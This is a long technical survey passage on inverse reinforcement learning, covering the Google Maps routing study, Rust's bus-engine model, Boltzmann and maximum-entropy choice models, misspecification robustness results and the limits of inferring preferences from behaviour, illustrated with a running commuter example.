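In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) trained the Google Maps system on 110 million trips and tested it on another 10 million. Its largest reward function had 360 million weights. The share of trips that exactly matched the suggested route rose by 16 per cent for driving and 24 per cent for mopeds and other two-wheelers, according to *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023). For driving worldwide, that share rose from 42.8 per cent under Google's hand-tuned system to 49.6 per cent, so drivers still took another route on about half of trips.

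The new method applies the soft recursion for a fixed number of steps and then assumes that the driver follows the best route to her destination. It is the maximum entropy method when the number of steps is unlimited, the Boltzmann-rational model when it is one, and a planner that never errs when it is zero. With a limit of ten steps, the method gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. At the commuter's junction, the old town would then get a bonus for its three streets only if they branch off within the next ten steps.

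Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider every nearby route but only approximate the rest of the trip. Their results fit that idea but give it little support, because the limit on steps hardly changed the accuracy. The table shows the share of driving routes that each combination predicted exactly in nine test cities.

| Reward function | No randomness | Boltzmann-rational | Maximum entropy | Limited horizon |
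|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| A weight for every road segment | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Network plus a weight for every segment | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

In each row, the three methods that allow for randomness score within one percentage point of each other. Moving from the simplest reward function to the richest raises each method's score by nearly five points. The success is therefore better evidence for the value of detailed features than for a particular account of how people choose.

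Exact matching also can't test the softmax rule, because it checks only the top-ranked route and ignores the odds of the others. Barnes and colleagues also report negative log-likelihood, which does depend on those odds and is better when lower. When they replaced the weighted sum with a weight for every segment, maximum entropy predicted more driving routes exactly, but its negative log-likelihood worsened from 4.4 to 26.7. When the model picked the wrong route, it gave far too little probability to the one the driver took. An observer needs accurate odds to infer how much a driver prefers one road. The Boltzmann-rational model also beat maximum entropy on negative log-likelihood in five of eight comparisons, so the ranking from the taxi study doesn't hold in general.

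Some of the learned weights do not reflect preferences. In Nottingham, Google's map treated one road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was almost never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm gave that segment a large positive reward. This was the right correction for a routing service, but the reward does not measure how much drivers like the road.

The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some drivers were presumably following Google's earlier suggestions. The researchers removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, where wrong turns and changes of plan would be most common. Both facts may make the drivers look more consistent with a single reward function than they are.

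### The bus company's engines

Economists had been fitting the same formula to real decisions for two decades before the taxi study. The standard example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In Iskhakov's description, each bus comes in once a month, and Zurcher either does ordinary maintenance or replaces the engine. Zurcher could see a great deal about each bus, but the model's main variable is mileage. Rust treated everything else Zurcher knew as a hidden payoff, and estimated the costs of running and replacing an engine by repeatedly guessing and adjusting them, much as researchers find reward weights.

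Suppose Zurcher replaces 1 engine in 100 each month at one mileage and 1 in 20 at a higher mileage. The log-odds of replacement rise from −4.60 to −2.94, so replacing the engine has become more attractive by about 1.65. A manager who thinks only about the current month would behave this way if old engines were much more expensive to run, but one who looks years ahead would do the same if they were only slightly more expensive, because he also counts the savings in later months. The same record is therefore consistent with quite different running costs, depending on how far ahead he plans.

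Rust wrote that the data "clearly reject" the hypothesis that Zurcher did not look ahead at all, but the p-value was 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2021) found errors in how the original analysis had processed the data and put the p-value at 0.078, though a later version concludes that the corrections leave the p-values essentially the same. With either p-value, this case gives only modest evidence for the planning part of the model, and the softmax rule for a single month, with no planning, describes Zurcher almost as well.

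Economists also use such estimates to predict what people would do under untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car owners' preferences while the tax on new cars was among the highest in the world. The study predicted that a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce pollution. Predicting the effects of such a change is a much harder test than predicting next month's engine replacements, but Denmark's car tax has varied too little for past data to show whether the prediction is right.

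### Where the model predicts well

Zurcher and the taxi drivers made the same kind of decision every working day in a place they knew, so they had little left to explore and few surprises distorted their estimates of what each option was worth. Some of the drivers using Google's app must have been in unfamiliar cities, but the app gave them the information they lacked.

The two routing studies also had unusually rich features, and the model's advantage was smaller outside driving, where the features were less rich. Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to the daily activities of 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey. They measured how many bits it takes to encode a person's day under each model, where fewer bits mean better predictions. Their model needed 118.3 bits, while a simple model in which each activity depends only on the one before needed 122.6. But their model also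 used age, gender and the time of day, and these may explain its entire 3.5 per cent advantage, without any need to assume that people are pursuing a reward.

All of these studies scored predictions of behaviour, but they could not check the fitted weights against what the drivers or Zurcher wanted, because no independent record of that existed.

### People pause and programs don't

Researchers often test imitation methods on demonstrations produced by another program, because it is easy to generate many of them. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the results of such tests also hold for human demonstrations. The team trained more than 500,000 agents with adversarial methods like the one Kim and colleagues built on, in which a judging network scores the imitation. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering in a nail with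 a simulated five-fingered hand, they had demonstrations from both a human operator and a trained program.

The settings that worked best for the program's demonstrations were often wrong for human demonstrations, and vice versa. Showing the judging network the demonstrator's actions as well as the resulting situations helped with most of the program's demonstrations but made imitation of humans worse. Imitation of humans also worked better with a smaller judging network and stronger safeguards against overfitting, which suggests that people's demonstrations contain more quirks that a network can overfit to.

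One difference Orsini and colleagues describe is that people stop to think. Imagine an operator who always holds her hand still for nine steps while she decides how to grip a door handle, then reaches for it. At that position she stays still on 90 per cent of steps and moves on the rest. If the record contains only her position, an observer using the softmax rule at temperature 1 wrongly infers that staying still is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more to her than moving.

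The model also gets the length of her pauses wrong. The real operator always waits nine steps. With a 10 per cent chance of moving at every step, a simulated operator would move at once 10 per cent of the time and wait 20 steps or more 12 per cent of the time. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that any model based only on the present state makes the shortest durations the most common, whereas the time people spend on an activity usually clusters around a typical value.

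Some of the gap between human and program demonstrations came from the way the tasks were set up. The operator could stop when she judged the job done, but the imitating agent always had to run for exactly 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues also suspect that some of the hammering demonstrations were failures. They had human data for only two tasks and caution against generalizing from them. The study still gives good reason to doubt any claim about people that rests only on simulated demonstrators, including demonstrators that follow the model being tested.

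### The same mistake every time

A stricter test is to give the model people's goal and check whether it predicts their actions. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, did this with Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together in a small kitchen. The goal is clear from the rules, so they didn't have to infer a reward. They computed the maximum causal entropy policy, which they call Boltzmann rationality, for that goal and used it to predict each player's next action. In all three kitchens, it did no better than guessing at random.

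This result is partly due to the players' inactivity. Most of their recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, but the model predicted that they would keep busy. The model did better once the researchers left those actions out, but it still did worse than a model trained on recordings of other players.

The more serious problem was that players kept making the same mistakes. A player who took an inefficient route round a counter would take it again the next time, but under maximum causal entropy, the first detour doesn't make a second more likely.

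Laidlaw and Dragan therefore moved the randomness from actions to policies. In their model, a person draws a whole policy π once and then keeps to it:

P(π) ∝ exp( β J(π) )

Here J(π) is the expected total reward from following the policy, and β is one divided by the temperature. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person may end up with a bad one and stick to it, whether out of habit, a mistaken belief or an unwillingness to think the problem through again.

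Suppose the commuter can have only two policies. Policy A takes road A on 95 per cent of mornings, and policy B takes road B on 95 per cent. Policy B is better by 1 in total, so at temperature 1 there is a 27 per cent chance that she has policy A and a 73 per cent chance that she has policy B. An observer who sees her take road A can update these chances with Bayes' rule.

| Mornings observed, all on road A | Chance of A tomorrow, softmax rule | Chance of A tomorrow, distribution over policies |
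|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 29% |
| 1 | 27% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 95% |

The game has far too many possible policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to turn a string of random numbers into a policy, with each string giving a different but consistent player. The researchers then generated games from 50,000 such players and trained a second network to predict a player's next action from all the player's earlier actions. Although neither network was trained on human games, the second predicted real players nearly as well as the model trained on recordings, using less than three minutes of each player's actions. When the researchers left out the "stay" actions, the second network was slightly less accurate than that model.

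Before accounting for reward, Laidlaw and Dragan's method assumes that people are consistent, meaning that a typical policy puts most of its probability on very few actions in each situation. Predictions got worse in every kitchen when they assumed less consistency, which is further evidence that players' errors persisted.

They did not use the new model to infer rewards. They argue that a model which can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't find the right reward when it is unknown. The two-road example also shows how much the choice of model changes the strength of the evidence. A commuter takes road A on 95 of 100 mornings. Under the softmax rule, the observer infers that she prefers it by 2.94 and can be nearly certain that she prefers it to some degree. If she instead drew a policy once and kept to it, the 100 mornings reflect a single draw, and they favour the A policy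 being better by 1 over its being worse by 1 by only 2.7 to one. To get stronger evidence, the observer would have to watch other people, because another 1,000 mornings of watching her would not raise that ratio.

### Two kinds of commuter in one record

Adding other people to the record helps only if they want the same things. Suppose that half the commuters in a town take road A on 95 per cent of mornings and the other half take road B on 95 per cent. Each group prefers its own road by

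ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9

In the pooled record, each road gets half of the trips, so an observer who fits one reward function concludes that the commuters are indifferent, although almost all of them prefer one road. If 70 per cent of the commuters belong to the first group, road A gets 68 per cent of the trips and the observer infers a mild preference for it of 0.75, which describes neither group.

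The pooled model predicts the traffic on each road perfectly but predicts individual commuters badly. It gives each commuter a 3 per cent chance of taking road A five mornings in a row, when 39 per cent of commuters would do so. An observer can therefore discover the two groups if the record shows who made each trip and includes several trips per person. With only one trip per person, the record would look the same as one from a single group with no preference between the roads.

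Google's trip data doesn't identify the travellers. Barnes and colleagues fit a separate reward function for each region, and a function from one region predicted routes less well in the others, so there are differences between places. But regional functions can't capture differences in what neighbours want. Barnes and colleagues propose personal reward functions as a next step.

### One person with several goals

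Pooling can also mislead within one person's record, as it did when the record omitted the commuter's school runs. If she has early meetings on half her mornings, but the record omits them, and she takes the motorway on 95 per cent of those mornings and the river road on 95 per cent of the others, she looks as indifferent between the two roads as the town does. Her goal can also change during a trip. If she sets out for the office, remembers that she has left her laptop at home and turns round, a model with one reward function must fit both directions with a single destination.

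Several recent methods allow for this by fitting a few reward functions and inferring which one is active at each step. They differ mainly in what can trigger a switch. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (2024) makes the next goal depend only on the current one. It can't represent a driver who gives up on the motorway after her third traffic jam, because her goal has stayed the same and only the number of jams has changed. SWIRL (Ke et al., 2025) adds recent history to the state, but this quickly increases the computation needed. In a maze with 127 positions, including just one earlier position requires 127² = 16,129 states.

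Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network with a memory, which learns what part of the past matters. At each step the network gives every goal k a weight f(k). The method then combines that weight with how well the goal explains the action the person took:

P(goal k | action a) = f(k) πₖ(a) / Σⱼ f(j) πⱼ(a)

where πₖ is the policy for goal k. If the network gives the commuter's "early meeting" goal a weight of 0.2 and she then takes the motorway, the probability of that goal rises to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04) ≈ 0.83. The algorithm uses these probabilities to decide how much each action should count towards each reward function, refits the reward functions and the network, and repeats. Each goal's policy here is Boltzmann-rational, so the bonus for further choices plays no part.

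Sheng and colleagues first tried the method on simulated travellers who had to cross a grid with barriers. Each barrier a traveller hit raised her chance of giving up and heading back by 15 percentage points, up to a limit of 90. The method predicted held-out behaviour better than maximum causal entropy with a single reward, and slightly better than hierarchical inverse Q-learning. It also recovered the travellers' two goals more accurately than either alternative.

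The main test on real behaviour used ten thirsty mice, which spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth where they could drink at most once every 90 seconds. SWIRL, hierarchical inverse Q-learning and an earlier method with smoothly changing rewards all used the same data. With three goals, the new method reached a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per move, the two methods typically gave the mouse's actual next move probabilities of about 52 and 48 per cent. The three goals looked like seeking water, returning home and exploring. The fit kept improving as the researchers added goals and levelled off only from four, but they chose three, partly because the task had two obvious goals and partly to allow a comparison with SWIRL.

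The evidence from people is more limited. Sheng and colleagues applied their method to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control and report that it again predicted best. The method divided the recordings into four phases, which they call approach, grasp, carry and idle. But an operator who wants to move a cup has to approach, grasp and carry it in that order, so the first three phases could be stages of one plan with a single goal, and the idle phase may just be the operator stopping to think.

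## How wrong can the inferred reward be when the model of the person is wrong?

Some models predict people better than maximum causal entropy does, but even those don't describe people exactly, so any observer's model of the commuter will be at least slightly wrong. The reward function the observer infers might then be slightly wrong too, or it might rank her options in the opposite order.

### A definition of robustness

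Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a model of behaviour as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Let g be the way the commuter really turns what she wants into what she does, and let f be the way the observer assumes. If her true reward function is R\*, the observer sees the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward function R̂ that explains it:

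f(R̂) = g(R\*)

The model is misspecified when f and g differ. It is robust to that difference if the observer still gets an acceptable answer whatever she wants, which means that for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂

The symbol ≡ means "equivalent", which Skalse and Abate define in two ways. Under the weaker standard, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, which is enough for a machine that will then find the best policy. Under the stronger standard, they must rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f gives an acceptable answer when f is correct, and that f can reproduce any behaviour g can produce. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the model.

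### What each model can survive

Skalse and Abate worked out which departures from each of the three standard models leave the answer acceptable.

| Assumed model | Optimal policies still right | Whole ranking still right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No departure | No departure |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any behaviour in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | Wrong temperature only |
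| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong temperature, and other departures with no simple description | Wrong temperature only |

An observer who assumes the commuter is optimal can't recover her full ranking, even if the assumption is true, because her choices show only which action is best.

The Boltzmann-rational model does much better by the weaker standard. The commuter's errors need not follow the exponential curve, and she can have lapses, as long as at every junction she takes the best action most often and equally good actions equally often. The condition fails if a habit or a short planning horizon makes a worse action the most likely one.

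Maximum causal entropy doesn't have the same tolerance, because of its bonus for further choices. Return to the junction where the motorway lies to the left and three old-town streets lie to the right. Suppose each old-town street is better than the motorway by 0.5, and the commuter is Boltzmann-rational at temperature 1. She turns right, which is the better turn, on 62 per cent of mornings. An observer who assumes maximum causal entropy expects a bonus of ln 3 for the three streets, and so solves

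0.5 = (street − motorway) + ln 3

The observer concludes that a street is worse than the motorway by 0.60. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would have got the right answer. Skalse and Abate therefore rank maximum causal entropy between the other two models for robustness.

### Why only the temperature can be wrong

In the proof, whatever reward function R the commuter has, the observer infers some reward function t(R) that explains her behaviour. Then f(t(R)) = g(R) for every R, so her real behaviour is always the assumed model applied to an altered reward function. The observer's ranking is right exactly when the alteration t preserves the ranking. We can therefore find every departure from the model that leaves the observer's ranking right by listing the alterations that preserve the ranking and applying the model after each one.

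Skalse and Abate prove that every such alteration is a combination of three:

- Multiply all rewards by the same positive number.
- Move reward to an earlier or later point in the trip so that the changes cancel. For example, pay the commuter 1 for entering the old town and charge her 1 for leaving it. (If she discounts later rewards, the charge has to be larger.) This is called potential shaping.
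- Move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average.

The second and third alterations leave the maximum causal entropy policy unchanged, so they can't produce behaviour that departs from the model. Multiplying all rewards by the same number changes the policy only as a different temperature would. The only remaining way for behaviour to depart from the model is therefore for the model's temperature to be wrong, which rescales the inferred rewards without changing the ranking of policies.

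The theorem's guarantee still applies if the temperature depends on what she wants, but not if it depends on where she is. So it doesn't apply if her choices are more random at complicated junctions, as the players' choices were in complicated games.

A wrong temperature also distorts the inferred reward when an observer combines different kinds of feedback. Suppose each minute of driving lowers the commuter's reward by 0.1 and each euro spent lowers it by 0.2, so she would pay 5 euros to save ten minutes. The observer estimates the first number from her driving and the second from a questionnaire. She drives in a hurry, at temperature 2, and fills in the questionnaire carefully, at temperature 0.5. If the observer assumes a temperature of 1 for both, the estimates are 0.05 per minute and 0.4 per euro, which imply that she would pay only 1.25 euros to save ten minutes.

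The observer can correct this by estimating a temperature for each kind of feedback, but only if the two kinds overlap. If the questionnaire also includes questions about minutes, her answers will imply a penalty of 0.2 per minute, four times the figure from her driving. The observer can then infer that her temperature is four times as high when she drives as when she answers the questionnaire.

### When the model is almost right

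Skalse and Abate (2023) expected that small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities would still lead to a roughly correct ranking. Their later results in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) contradict this. They report that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

To measure such errors, Skalse and Abate remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect the ranking of policies, rescale the rest to a length of one, and take half the straight-line distance between the results. This measure is 0 when two reward functions rank policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the share of the available reward that someone could lose by relying on the wrong function.

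By this measure, even a tiny change in behaviour can cause the largest possible error. At temperature 1, a commuter who prefers the motorway by 0.01 takes it on 50.25 per cent of mornings, and one who prefers the old road by 0.01 takes the motorway on 49.75 per cent. Two commuters with opposite preferences therefore differ in behaviour by only half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem affects every model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, including both softmax models.

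Such weak preferences are the ones at issue when an observer tries to interpret a nearly even split, so they can't be dismissed as unimportant. Setting a minimum size for reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can be large in ways that never affect behaviour, like the payment and charge for visiting the old town. The minimum would have to apply to the part that does affect behaviour.

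Errors in the discount factor distort the inferred reward in a different way. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a reward of 100 one step later counts for 90 now. Suppose two commuters both discount at 0.9 and can stop at a café on the way to work. The first gets nothing from the stop, while the second gets 90 from it and loses 100 one step later, a loss that cancels the gain once it is discounted. Neither cares whether she stops, so they behave identically.

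If someone then plans for them with a discount factor of 0.95, stopping is still worth 0 to the first commuter but 90 − 95 = −5 to the second, or −500 if the rewards are a hundred times as large. However close the two discount factors are, a large enough pair of rewards can make this difference outweigh everything else. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who gets the discount factor even slightly wrong can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

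They prove the same for transition probabilities. Suppose the motorway is clear nine mornings in ten. One commuter gets a reward of 1 from taking it in any traffic, while another gets 2 when it is clear and −8 when it is jammed, which also averages 1. The two commuters behave identically until jams become three times as common, when the average stays at 1 for the first but falls to −1 for the second.

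These are worst cases over all conceivable reward functions, and an observer can rule some of them out in advance. If rewards can depend only on actions, not their outcomes, the two motorway commuters have the same reward function. But the second commuter's score of 1 then reflects today's traffic, so it will be wrong when the traffic changes.

### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they also first prove a negative result. When actions vary continuously, any record of behaviour is compatible with a person who fits the model almost exactly but whose inferred reward is badly wrong.

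We can adapt the idea to a driver who may leave home at any moment between eight and nine. The observer sees her leave once, at nine, and infers that she likes to leave late. In fact she likes to leave early, but is strangely drawn to a tiny fraction of a second around nine. She rarely leaves within that interval, so the model describes her almost perfectly over many mornings. Yet she is more likely to leave at that moment than at any other single moment, so the observation is not a fluke by Hong and colleagues' definition.

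They call this construction adversarial, because it puts the quirk exactly where the recorded actions happen to be. A real person's quirks have no reason to follow the observer's record. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions under which the error stays small, and proved that

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) · D

Here D is the average extra log-loss from forecasting the person's actions with the assumed model, given her true reward weights. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probabilities of actions curve as the weights change. The bound requires this curvature to be positive everywhere, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is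 best when the reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

Even where the condition holds, c can be very small. For one softmax choice between two options at temperature 1, c is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the options at the most lopsided split the observer considers possible. If all possible splits are close to even, c is about 0.25 and the squared error is at most about 8 times D. The bound rises to about 200 times D if the observer considers a 99/1 split possible.

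If the commuter lapses on 4 per cent of mornings and one road is better by 5, an observer who ignores her lapses infers a difference of 3.61, a squared error of 1.9. That is more than a hundred times the extra log-loss from forecasting her choices with the softmax rule at the true difference, which is only 0.017.

Hong and colleagues also prove that D grows at most in proportion to a person's error about the discount factor or the transition probabilities. For the transition probabilities, the multiplier is

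2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. In their own grid experiments, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, this comes to 100,000. An error of 0.01 in the probabilities would then limit D only to 1,000, which is no practical limit at all. The case for optimism therefore depends on the experiments.

### The experiments

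In the grid experiments, a simulated person could head for a distant goal past patches of lava or settle for a nearer stop worth 1. The observer had to infer the value of the distant goal, which was 3. Moves did not go as intended 30 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues made the simulated person either underestimate this risk or care too little about later rewards, and gradually increased the bias. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred reward was small when the assumed model was close to the person's real behaviour, and grew less than proportionally as the gap widened.

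They found much the same in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues used, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position. This time the simulated pilots either misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. These players tended not to allow enough for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal pilot and mixed in increasing amounts of the imitator. As the model came closer to the human policy, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate.

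This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The researchers had to infer only one number, and they improved the model by moving it directly towards the right answer. Someone who improves a model of commuters by adding habits may correct one error but leave another that had partly cancelled it, making the inferred reward less accurate. The experiment also treated the program's imitation as the true human policy, so it could not show the effects of anything the imitation missed.

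### What a known bias reveals

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with a range of biases from the psychological literature. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, assuming the wrong model of a person could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and these errors shrank as the model improved. Hong and colleagues add that an observer who knows the type of bias could infer the reward better from a biased person than from an optimal one.

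For example, an impatient commuter can enjoy a view worth 1 immediately or drive to a free parking space worth θ. She always takes the option she values more, but she halves the value of a reward for every stretch of road she has to drive to reach it. From home, the space is two stretches away, so she values it at θ/4 and chooses the view. From the gym, it is one stretch away, so she values it at θ/2 and chooses the space. An observer who knows how impatient she is can conclude that θ is between 2 and 4.

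A perfectly patient commuter would choose the space from both places, which would show only that θ is more than 1. The bias makes the impatient commuter's choices depend on the size of the reward as well as on which reward is larger. But suppose the observer assumes she is patient but noisy. If she starts from home and from the gym equally often, her choices are evenly split, and the observer infers that θ is 1, which is outside the true range.

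The observer needs to learn about her impatience from another source, because one can't infer both her bias and her reward function from the same record without further assumptions.

### Options she didn't have

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that this error, called choice set misspecification, can be catastrophic.

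Suppose the commuter likes the river road more than the inland road by 1, but roadworks close it on nine mornings out of ten. She takes it on 73 per cent of the mornings when it is open, which is 7.3 per cent of all mornings. An observer who doesn't know about the roadworks infers

ln(0.073 / 0.927) ≈ −2.5

and concludes that she strongly dislikes the river. If the reward function has a feature for river views, the observer will then steer her away from every other road with a view.

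The opposite mistake can do less harm. Suppose she sometimes takes a ferry that the observer doesn't know exists, and the observer discards those mornings. If independence of irrelevant alternatives holds, the observer still infers the right difference in reward between the two roads. The inferred difference can be wrong if the ferry is more like one road than the other, or if she can choose the ferry only after taking one of the turns.

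### Why the two sets of results differ

Skalse and Abate's theorems are compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound because they measure error differently. The two commuters described earlier prefer opposite roads by 0.01, so an observer who mistakes one for the other is wrong by 0.02. That error is negligible as a distance between reward weights, but it reverses the ranking of the two roads. If the observer then chooses a road for the commuter, she loses only 0.01 a trip, though that is the whole difference between the roads for her.

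Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one set of reward weights fits the person's behaviour best. This rules out pairs like the café commuters, who behave identically although their reward functions differ. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption. Using a short list of features can make the assumption true, but the inferred reward is then right only if the list includes what the person cares about.

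The experiments are probably the better guide when the commuter has clear preferences, the list of features is well chosen, and the observer has mostly captured her bias. The worst cases matter more when her choices are nearly even, when the observer has little idea what she cares about, or when someone plans to use the reward function somewhere else.

### Prediction, imitation and new plans

A model with the wrong reward function can still predict behaviour perfectly. At the junction where each old-town street is better than the motorway by 0.5, the observer who assumed maximum causal entropy inferred that the motorway was better by 0.60. The fitted model still predicts exactly how often the commuter turns right, 62 per cent of mornings, because the error in the inferred reward cancels the error in the assumption about how she chooses.

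A self-driving car that copied this fitted policy would also behave just as she does. But if its designers had it maximise the inferred reward, it would take the motorway every morning, and she would lose 0.5 per trip compared with the best route. This is because the designers would be using the inferred reward without the model of behaviour that had cancelled its error.

Skalse and Abate note that an inferred reward function that ranks policies correctly will still do so from a different starting point, so the ranking will hold if the commuter moves to another house on the same road network. They prove that this isn't guaranteed when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, even if the observer's model of her was correct. Hong and colleagues likewise say that they can't bound the loss in an unknown new environment, because some environments greatly amplify small errors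 in the reward.

A change to the road network can also expose an error that earlier predictions did not reveal. If the city closes two of the three old-town streets, the observer's model no longer adds the bonus of ln 3, so it predicts that the commuter will turn right on only 35 per cent of mornings. The commuter still turns right on 62 per cent, because she is Boltzmann-rational and the remaining street is as good as before.

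## Can an observer tell indifference from other causes of varied behaviour?

A commuter takes the motorway on half her mornings and the old road on the rest. If both roads leave her the same further choices, an observer who assumes maximum causal entropy concludes that she is indifferent. But other causes can produce the same split. She may prefer the old road and have a motorway habit just strong enough to cancel the preference. She may still be trying out the old road, or keep misjudging what it is worth. She may not look far enough ahead to see that one road ends at a free parking space, or she may want different things on different days.

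### What behaviour alone can't settle

More data of the same kind won't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. They call the rule that turns her reward function into her policy a planner, which includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. The observer has to find a planner p and a reward function R that together produce her policy π:

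p(R) = π

They prove that any reward function can satisfy this equation. Whatever R the observer proposes, one possible planner ignores it and always returns π.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes an explanation out. By that measure, three useless explanations are about as simple as any can be:

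- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces π.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Running the planner on the reward function produces π, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than π. Each of these three is π plus a few lines of code. A sensible explanation must also specify how much of her behaviour is error, such as how strong her habit is, and π doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character.

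Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't even show whether they like or dislike something. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, reversing the sign of both explains it equally well and takes hardly any extra code. For example, a commuter who wants to arrive early and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to arrive late and always does the opposite of what would achieve it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, but two accounts of a person's preferences are not, because someone who wants to help that person would do opposite things depending on which is true.

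Watching her on other road networks doesn't remove this ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite a result that observing behaviour in several environments narrows down the reward function under maximum causal entropy, but that result assumes her planner is known.

The observer therefore needs an assumption about her planner or reward function that can't be inferred from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet, although he has been betting as if he held the only cards that beat it. She may want the money and think he probably doesn't have those cards, or she may be in love with him, believe he has them and want him to win. To tell which, an observer could watch what she does when she knows Bob's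 cards, but would have to assume that she then acts sensibly.

### Tests that separate the causes

An observer who assumes that people are roughly sensible can narrow the explanations to a few and test them by changing the situation. The table uses the example of an even split between two roads and lists, for each possible cause, the change most likely to reveal it.

| Cause of the even split | Change to make | What she does if this is the cause |
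|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Multiply all the payoffs by ten | Still splits evenly, whereas a weak preference would become clearer |
| A reason missing from the record | Present exactly the same choice again | Makes the same choice, whereas someone choosing afresh would switch half the time |
| Noisy learning | Show her what the other road would have given | Still makes errors, whereas exploration would stop |
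| Exploration | Tell her that this is her last trip | Takes the road she expects to be better |
| Habit | Make the outcome of one road worthless to her | Keeps taking that road |
| Short-sighted planning | Start her closer to the distant reward | Begins to choose the road that leads to it |
| Grouping similar roads together | Open a near-copy of the old road | Still takes the motorway half the time, not a third |
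| Mixed goals | Fit each person and each kind of day separately | Shows strong and opposite preferences |

Earlier experiments have used most of these changes, but their results need careful interpretation. When a choice is repeated, an indifferent person would reverse it half the time, but people reversed only about a quarter of their choices in the gambling studies that Sanborn and colleagues review. If everyone were equally consistent, that rate would mean that they favoured one gamble in each pair about 85 per cent of the time, and so were not nearly indifferent even between gambles that looked almost equal to the experimenter. Preferences can also drift between repetitions, but more than 14 per cent of repeated choices were still inconsistent in one analysis that allowed for people's gradual shift towards safer gambles.

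Raising the stakes has a similar weakness. At temperature 1, someone who prefers the motorway by 0.1 takes it 52.5 per cent of the time, and multiplying the payoffs by ten should raise that to 73 per cent. But people in the two-player games made noisier choices when the stakes were higher, which could hide the change. A learner whose errors grow in proportion to the payoffs would not change her choices at all.

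Changing the number of remaining choices may work only the first time a person is tested. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, people gave payouts different weights in short and long games during their first session of the Horizon Task, but the same weight in both during their second.

These tests also require knowing something about what she wants. Raising the stakes is informative only if she wants more money, and the devaluation test fails if she still wants the outcome. A person with the opposite desires and a planner that always acts against those desires would give the same result in every row.

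### How long she takes to decide

An observer may learn more by timing a person's choices. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* describes research finding that people tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they like both equally. So if someone splits her choices evenly but makes them quickly, that suggests she isn't indifferent.

Psychologists usually explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) writes the balance of evidence at time t as

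S(t) = v t + B(t)

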